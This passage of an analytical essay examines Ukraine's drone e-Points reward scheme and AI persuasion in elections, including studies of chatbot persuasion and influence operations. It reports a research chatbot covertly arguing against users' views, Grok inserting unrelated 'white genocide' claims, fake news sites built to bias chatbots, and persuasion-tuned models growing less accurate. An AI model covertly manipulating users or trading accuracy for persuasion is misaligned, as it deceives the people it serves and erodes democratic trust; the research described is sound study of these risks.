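UNITED24 Media (2025) reported that more than 400 units, about 95% of those that fly drones, had joined the scheme by mid-2025. Units can now earn points for reconnaissance and for using ground robots to carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, as well as for strikes. The defence ministry's *Updated e-Points system* added snipers, helicopters and mobile air-defence teams, and a points multiplier for new ways of using uncrewed systems.

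### Setting the price of a target

Officials adjust the points to reflect military priorities. Shevko describes monthly meetings between the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and leading drone commanders, one of which led to a higher value for infantry. The reported value of an infantryman rose from 2 points to 6 and then to 12, although accounts differ on the dates. The reported value of a destroyed tank fell from 40 points in a 2025 BBC report to 8 by that August in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also reported 25 points for a drone pilot. The government now keeps the full list secret.

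An analyst in Kyiv told the BBC that capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) notes that evacuating a wounded comrade by robot also scores more than hitting an infantry position. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that a points scheme can encourage soldiers to obey the law of armed conflict, and that a fast official supply route removes the need to buy weapons elsewhere.

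Deciding that a prisoner is worth ten dead soldiers is judgement in Lindsay's sense, and a person still has to make that decision. The scheme lets headquarters quickly pass it on to hundreds of units, much as a trading firm might change its programs' loss limits.

### The reported results

UNITED24 Media reported that confirmed kills doubled within a month after the value of an infantryman rose from 2 points to 6. After it rose to 12, drone units in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice the figure for October 2024, according to The Independent. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence put the total for March 2026 at more than 35,300, with more than 151,200 targets hit, in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026).

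The points probably changed what units aimed at, because pilots can easily switch targets and the rewards were large. It is much less clear how many extra casualties the scheme caused, because Ukraine also had more drones and Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward. Casualties also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover. The official totals combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to fight.

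A higher reward can increase the number of confirmed kills without any increase in actual kills. Suppose a unit kills 100 soldiers in a month and gets usable video of 40. If the new reward persuades it to send a second drone more often, it might film 80 of the next 100. Its confirmed kills would double while the enemy's losses stayed the same, though headquarters would benefit from knowing more about what was happening.

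### Faster supply and better records

Soldiers who like the scheme mostly talk about supplies. Units use up drones very quickly, and a member of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade told the BBC that the points helped to replace them. Delivery has apparently improved too. In June 2025 Shevko quoted a company commander who had been waiting since January for drones her unit had earned. Eight days for an item in stock would be much faster, even if other items take longer.

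Competition also gets equipment to people who have shown they can use it, and manufacturers learn which products soldiers choose. *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) quotes a supporter, Zhluktenko, who said that units were choosing targets that better fitted the army's strategy instead of just hitting whatever was nearby. When headquarters wants more targets of a certain type destroyed, it can raise the reward for them, which gives units a direct reason to respond.

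The scheme's records matter most for assessing Lindsay's argument that war can't provide a large data set. Every approved claim attaches a checked label to a piece of video, which developers need to train a system to recognise targets, and the ministry says the data already supports AI training. Ukraine has therefore produced at least part of such a data set.

The data set is skewed, though, because points give units little reason to upload a miss, an attack on a decoy, or footage of a civilian car that the pilot correctly left alone. A developer who used only approved claims would have thousands of examples of what to attack and very few of what to spare. Other drone footage could fill this gap, but someone would have to collect and label it without the help of the points.

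### Chasing points

Critics say some units now fight for points. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and would attack vehicles that were already disabled. Such attacks can be useful, because the enemy may tow a disabled vehicle away and repair it, but units have the same incentive to attack for points whether or not a repair is likely. Al-Majdalani connects such behaviour to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

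Shevko found that some drone teams had chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. Others kept intelligence from neighbouring units or moved drones from quiet parts of the front to busy ones, where there were more targets. A sector may be quiet because someone is guarding it, but deterring an attack earns no points. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, complained that the point values left no incentive to hunt the air-defence systems that shoot down Ukraine's most expensive aircraft.

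Units can also miss out on points for work they can't film. A soldier in the 411th regiment told Shevko that his unit flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind enemy lines but got no credit because it couldn't confirm the results. When several weapons hit the same target, it isn't always clear from the videos which one deserves the points.

These complaints mostly date from 2025, and officials have responded to some of them by raising the point value of infantry targets and adding points for reconnaissance. The evidence is a handful of interviews, so it is unclear how common the bad behaviour was. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands one of the leading drone regiments, blamed a minority of selfish commanders. In many units only about a fifth of drones came from the scheme, which limits both its harm and its benefit.

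Still, this is what we would expect from lesson 5. Without anyone having to design a bad strategy, people trying to raise their scores found gaps in the scoring, even though they knew what the score was for and their lives depended on the outcome.

### An enemy that changes the game

Ukrainian officials can change the points, but they can't stop Russia from changing how it fights. Most FPV drones were originally controlled by radio, and each side learned to jam the other's signals. When pilots switched frequencies, the other side jammed those too. Then both armies began flying drones that trail a hair-thin fibre-optic cable, often for 10 kilometres or more. Jammers can't block a signal inside a cable, so an expensive defence stopped working against these drones. The cable adds weight, though, and can snag or break. Soldiers have also hung nets over supply roads to stop the drones.

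No trader can do anything like this to a rival on an exchange, because the permitted moves stay the same. In Ukraine, the available moves depend partly on what the enemy did last month, so a system trained on last year's battles may have learned to fly, or to recognise vehicles, in conditions that no longer exist.

The points can themselves cause some of this change. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that Russian forces pulled their equipment back because drones were destroying it so quickly, and relied more on small groups of infantry. Ukraine then doubled the reward for hitting soldiers. On 4 December 2026, officials announced five times as many points for shooting down the new jet-powered versions of Russia's Shahed attack drones as for the propeller-driven ones, according to Finance.ua's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних «шахедів»*.

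Each revision comes after the enemy has adapted, and until then units have a reason to pursue the old priority. The scheme therefore works only while people keep correcting it. That doesn't make it a bad idea, since ordinary orders go out of date too, and a new points value probably reaches pilots faster than a new doctrine would.

### How long it takes to recognise skill

A score can be easy to count and still be a very poor measure of skill. Suppose an investment fund beats the return on cash by 10 percentage points a year on average, and its yearly results typically vary by 10 points around that average. Its Sharpe ratio is the first number divided by the second, or 1.

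Luck matters less over a longer period. If one year's result has little bearing on the next, the likely error in a fund's average return shrinks with the square root of the number of years, *T*. With a Sharpe ratio of *S*, the average is *S* × √*T* times its likely error. Statisticians commonly ask for a multiple of about 2 before they rule out luck, which requires

*T* = (2/*S*)² years.

At a ratio of 1, that takes four years. At 0.5, it takes 16 years, and at 10, about two weeks. A very fast trading firm might reach 10 because the luck in its thousands of small trades largely cancels out. So the easily readable payoffs that make trading suitable for machines are found mainly in fast trading. A slow fund can measure its profit or loss every day and may still wait years to find out whether its strategy works.

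The same arithmetic applies to drone pilots. If the usual success rate is 30% and one pilot's true rate is 40%, it takes about 84 attacks for that difference to reach twice the standard error. A busy pilot could fly that many fairly soon. A general who wins 60% of offensives, when an average general would win 50%, would need about 100 comparable offensives to show that this wasn't luck, far more than any general fights. Even the pilot's 84 attacks may not be comparable if the enemy gets a new jammer halfway through.

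A high rank can also come from luck. If 400 units were all equally good, about nine would still score at least two standard deviations above the average each month. Ukraine gives its high scorers more equipment, which helps them score again. One pilot compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club that starts without money never catches up. The units that score highest over many months are probably better than average, but their scores also reflect better equipment, busier sectors and perhaps early luck.

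### Points and the aim of the war

Lindsay's argument is strongest on the purpose of the destruction. In January 2026 President Zelenskyy said that the best level of Russian losses would be about 50,000 a month, more than the reinforcements Russia could send. The March total was about 70% of that. By May, Fedorov, who had started the scheme as digital minister and now ran the defence ministry, said that for five months in a row Russia had lost more soldiers than it could mobilise.

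The plan is coherent, and the points serve it well. But its success depends on how Russia responds to the losses, and drone footage can't show that. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, told The Washington Post that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but wasn't going to run out of them. Russia might also recruit more people, change its tactics, or decide that the territory was worth the losses. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that killing infantry would not be enough to win, and thought it more important to control the area further behind the front, where the 411th regiment had been flying without credit.

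*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. It compares precise targeting to a fine watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is set three hours slow. American forces found and struck insurgents in Afghanistan very efficiently for years, but the Taliban retook the country. The comparison is a little unfair to Ukraine, which is defending itself against an invading army and needs to destroy much of it. Even so, a unit's points can rise every month while the war gets no closer to an end that Ukraine would accept.

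### Why armies adopt AI quickly

One objection to Lindsay is that armies are using AI anyway. Law professor Scott Sullivan describes how quickly they have adopted it in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). Israel used AI systems in Gaza to increase the number of targets it identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. In February 2026 the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran, less than a day after the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk.

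Sullivan is answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, because organisations are cautious and changing how people work is expensive. They accept that military AI may be different, and Sullivan gives three reasons why it is. First, armies fear falling behind a rival, so they adopt tools before they know how well the tools work. The Pentagon's strategy says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and threatens to review the resources of exercises and experiments that don't make meaningful use of AI. Second, much of the harm from mistakes falls on other people, including taxpayers and civilians near a target. Third, secrecy and the confusion of battle make mistakes hard to discover. Often nobody can establish who was in a building that a missile destroyed, whereas a judge may notice when a chatbot invents a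 legal case.

Sullivan's account weakens the reply to Lindsay. A trading firm will eventually switch off a program that keeps losing money, so long use is some evidence that a program works. An army can use a system for years without learning whether it works. The jump to 100 targets a day is evidence of speed, but the accuracy of those targets is still disputed. Armies could buy a great deal of AI even if Lindsay is right that war is a poor setting for it.

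Ukraine's results are a better reply because enemy fire tests its equipment every day. The President of Ukraine (2026) said in January that drones destroy more than 80% of enemy targets. He later described drones and ground robots taking a Russian position without infantry, although he gave no place or date and nobody has confirmed it independently. But people still fly many of these drones by remote control, so their success is only partly due to AI.

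Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Software that steers a drone over the last stretch after it has lost its signal has a clear task, a quick result and many chances to practise. Software that advises a general on whether to attack has none of these. Lindsay himself recommends looking at separate tasks, so the remaining disagreement is largely about how many military tasks people can make like steering the drone.

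### Bounded systems in combat

The points scheme suggests that they can do so more often than Lindsay's list of conditions implies. Ukraine built an institution with agreed forms of evidence, people to check it and a common unit of value. This supports Lindsay's more general point that automation depends on institutions, but it also shows that a government can create some of them during a war. However, Kyiv can referee only its own units. It can refuse their claims or change their rewards, but it has no such power over the Russian army.

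Lesson 1 therefore holds in war for narrow tasks whose results someone can check within minutes, such as identifying a vehicle or guiding a drone to it. People have to set the targets and revise them far more often than a trading firm revises its rules. The lesson has little support for the conduct of a campaign, because there are too few comparable trials and the people in charge may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. This war, like the trading and cyber cases, includes no contest between bounded systems and capable autonomous agents.

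So far, the scheme has tested how people respond to points more than how machines do, and people can ignore a score. Fedorenko told Shevko about two units that had destroyed three vehicles together. Each commander insisted that the other take the credit for one of them, and one said, "You need the drones more than we do." A program trained to collect points would have claimed the vehicle unless its developers had also rewarded it for helping other units.

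## AI persuasion in elections and influence campaigns

Every election produces a score, the vote count, whereas Ukraine had to invent one for its drone units. The law sets in advance who may vote and how officials will count the ballots, and courts can settle disputes about the count. But elections produce a result only every few years, while a trading program may get thousands of results in a day.

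Elections almost completely lack the narrow action space of financial markets. Voting is a simple action, but people can try to win votes by knocking on doors, buying advertisements, starting a newspaper or forging a recording, and some of those who try live abroad. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. Researchers think its creators wanted AI chatbots to absorb the material and favour certain candidates in their answers, a tactic that few people writing campaign law a decade ago would have anticipated.

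### AI against debaters and canvassers

Within this open contest, a single conversation can be a bounded task, with one claim to defend, one listener and a measurable change of opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

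AI moved people about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win cash bonuses. Nineteen professional canvassers managed 6.9. Many of the debaters then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the same AI, and they reached 9.7 points, which wasn't clearly better than before.

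The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI increased the average gift by about 21p, and the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

AI's advantage came largely from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

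Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was not detectable either.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, which voters seldom do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

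One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. If we count support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote for it, those shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points.

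*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with ordinary campaigning by whether people receive a message and whether they then accept it. A chatbot that covertly made an argument about basic income did badly at both steps. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered them towards economics, yet 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. The researchers estimated that the argument moved those who did see it by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

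Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within 24 hours of that survey, the covert effect was about 0.10, still less than a third of the open conversation's. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, so a bolder company might achieve a larger effect, at a higher risk of discovery.

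### Opponents and counter-messages

Campaigns face the same shortage of attention. In late September 2026, just over five weeks before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Voters who pay attention have usually heard from the other side too. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

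Chatbots can argue for either side. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by ten points or more. Effects were smaller in the American presidential race. According to Brewminate's summary of the work, which Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points towards him.

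Each participant talked to only one of the two chatbots, so the results show that both sides can gain but not what happens when the same voter hears both. If the effects simply add up, they mostly cancel. Suppose two campaigns each get 200,000 people to talk to their chatbots and persuade 5% of them to switch sides. Each gains 10,000 votes from the other, and the result doesn't change. If one campaign reaches 300,000 people instead, it gains 15,000 votes and loses 10,000. In an otherwise tied race, it ends 5,000 up and its rival 5,000 down, so it leads by 10,000. Greater reach is therefore an advantage even when the chatbots are equally good. If one campaign refuses to use a chatbot while the other reaches 200,000 people, 10,000 votes change sides and the first campaign falls 20,000 behind.

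In 2024, Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for rival answers to reading-comprehension questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. Judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. The arguments evidently didn't cancel out, because the debater arguing for the correct answer had an advantage. But the debaters could quote passages that software had checked against the story, and the judges were trying to find the correct answer. Voters have no such shared text, and many political choices have no correct answer.

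### Two front operations

Foreign influence campaigns have to find an audience before they can persuade anyone. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helped them produce and translate material but didn't solve the problem of distributing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that dealt with that problem largely by using people and institutions that already had an audience.

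The first was Russian and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under the invented name Mia Clark. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) explains that the operators hired, paid and directed researchers. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research, and the staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

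NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Making fake material with AI was a minority of their work. In Peru, they posed as education officials and emailed schools, asking them to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. At least one school held such an event, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

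In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of impact, on which most campaigns score 1 or 2.

The operators of the Iranian campaign, which OpenAI rated 4, invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to real publications. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, carried nearly 100 of the articles (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. AI probably mattered more here than in the Russian case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence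 operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a similar Iranian group would have struggled much more a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

These ratings measure how far a story spread. An official denial shows that a rumour reached influential people, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine, and the denial may have spread the rumour further. DiResta (2026) likewise says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. The operators' own accounts are little help, because some of their reports exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they hadn't caused.

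### Forty thousand people for one percentage point

Those reports were possible partly because nobody in Moscow could easily check them. Even an honest campaign with good statisticians struggles to learn whether it has won any votes.

Suppose a campaign sends a message to one randomly chosen group of voters and nothing to another, then compares how they vote. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

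16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people, where *p* is the share voting for the candidate. In a close race *p* is about 0.5, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. Detecting a one-point shift then takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 people in each group. A half-point shift takes 160,000.

A campaign also can't make people listen. If only one in ten of the people it contacts talk to its chatbot, a one-point effect on those who talk becomes a tenth of a point across everyone contacted. Detecting this with a simple comparison of a treatment group and a control group takes four million people in each. Ballots are secret, so the campaign must either ask people how they voted or compare official counts from whole districts.

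The basic income experiment had this problem. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, the one-point shift had a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which is compatible with no effect and with one large enough to decide many elections. Velez and colleagues barely detected a small effect on their finer scale of attitudes.

Campaigns therefore optimise for things they can count sooner than votes, such as clicks, donations or survey answers. Any of these can diverge from votes. An outrageous post may get most of its clicks from people who already agree with it or who hate it. An opinion given in a survey straight after a conversation may have faded by polling day. Attitudes can also be a poor guide to action. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites an earlier study by much of the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026),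 as evidence that AI's effects on what people think and on what they do can be uncorrelated. Packing a conversation with information, the best way to change attitudes, was less effective at producing political action.

A campaign gets slower and less clear feedback than a drone unit, which learns within minutes whether it hit a vehicle. The campaign could train a chatbot on survey answers for months and find out only on election night that improving those answers had not won votes. It could also lose for an unrelated reason and not learn whether the training had worked.

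Votes are an imperfect measure of whether an election went well. Suppose a candidate trails by 480 votes to 520. Persuading 21 opposing voters to switch would win the election by 501 to 499. Convincing 41 of them that voting is pointless would also win it, by 480 to 479. Both count as wins, but the second leaves 41 people out of the decision. A campaign can also win by making false claims or by persuading its supporters that any defeat must be fraud. The resulting distrust harms later elections, but that harm doesn't show up in the current vote count.

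### Who can stop a campaign

Election officials control the ballots much as an exchange controls its orders, but nobody has that kind of control over the campaign.

| Referee | What it can stop | Speed | Can it undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange or market regulator | All trading on a venue, or across several | Seconds to minutes | Sometimes, by cancelling trades |
| Electoral commission | Mostly breaches of rules on money and disclosure, often through fines | Usually months | Rarely by itself |
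| Online platform or AI company | Accounts and content on its own service | Minutes after discovery, but discovery can take months | No |
| Court | Particular illegal acts, or an election itself | Days to months | Yes, by ordering a new vote |

Electoral commissions are slow partly by design, since a quick decision against one party could swing an election. The US Federal Election Commission can open an investigation only if four of its six members agree, and no party may hold more than three seats. Its powers are also of little use against someone in Russia using a false name.

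Platforms can act faster, but only on what they find on their own services. The Iranian group's first known article appeared in July 2025 and its last in October 2026. Its operators, like the Russians, used virtual private networks to hide their location. Closing their ChatGPT accounts didn't remove the articles, because the decision to remove them was up to each publisher. Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages, but the posts on Daily Kos, an American political site, were still up when NPR reported on them.

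The owner of a platform may also take a side. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. If an owner did this deliberately during an election, the company best placed to stop the campaign would be running it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch such changes by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. This seems worthwhile, though it would work less well for chatbots that tailor their answers to each user's history.

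Courts can annul an election, but this is far more disruptive than an exchange cancelling trades. In November 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December, two days before the runoff. Officials later barred Georgescu from running again, and Romanians elected another candidate in May 2025.

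The court had little time and no way to measure how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone. A new vote can't restore the original contest, because everyone has seen the first result and many on the losing side will believe the authorities stole it.

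### The free-speech objection

Some countries forbid campaigning for a day or two before a vote, which is the nearest thing in politics to a scheduled trading halt. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, during one of these bans, someone posted a fake recording in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The ban didn't stop the forger, but it made it harder for politicians and news organisations to respond. If only law-abiding people observe a halt, it gives a lasting advantage to those who ignore it.

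In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that an Alabama law making it a crime to campaign on election day violated the First Amendment. The state had prosecuted a newspaper editor for an editorial published on the morning of an election. It argued that the law protected voters from last-minute accusations that nobody had time to answer. The court replied that people could still make such accusations the day before, and the law would then stop anyone from answering them on election day.

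People who object to political halts on free-speech grounds also worry about who would control them. A market regulator can pause all trading without deciding which investors are right, but an official who stops a political message has to decide which side is right, and often owes the job to one of the competitors. This objection is stronger because persuasion is hard to measure. If detecting a one-point effect takes a careful experiment with 80,000 people, an official who claims that a video is about to swing an election is mostly guessing.

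The objection seems decisive against a general power to halt campaigns, and strong against fast removal of political claims that an official considers false. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material on these grounds. The objection is much weaker against rules that don't depend on the opinion expressed. A platform can close accounts that impersonate a school authority without deciding whether Bandera was a villain, and a government can require campaigns to disclose who paid for a chatbot. Such rules wouldn't stop a convincing forgery the night before a vote. Democracies may have to accept some of that risk, because giving an official enough power to eliminate it could do more damage than a forgery would.

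### Bounded persuaders and open campaigns

Lesson 1, that bounded systems can compete when people set their strategy, is well supported for single conversations. The models in the persuasion experiments had a set position, instructions on how to argue and a limited number of turns, and they beat skilled people without choosing any goals of their own. The evidence is much weaker for whole campaigns. The Russian operators relied on hired researchers and deceived teachers, and used AI for paperwork and some forgery. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI. They were still competitive by the standards of such campaigns, so people can evidently run a far-reaching operation without handing its strategy to an autonomous agent. It is unknown whether such an agent would do better, since it would have the same trouble measuring its effect on votes.

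Lesson 4, that outside halts and limits can contain failures, applies to vote counting but only partly to campaigning. Officials can recount ballots, and courts can order a new election. During a campaign, each platform can police its own users, but no one can stop every message at once, and in a democracy probably no one should be able to. Limits set in advance, such as spending rules, disclosure and audits of chatbots, look more useful than an emergency stop.

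The evidence for lesson 5 is stronger than in the military cases because it comes from machines as well as people. In 2025 Hackenburg led another study, with nearly 77,000 participants, which tested ways of making language models more persuasive on political issues. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers had asked only for persuasion, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A campaign that trains a chatbot on votes, or on survey answers that stand in for them, should expect the same loss of accuracy unless it also rewards accuracy, which its opponents may not do.
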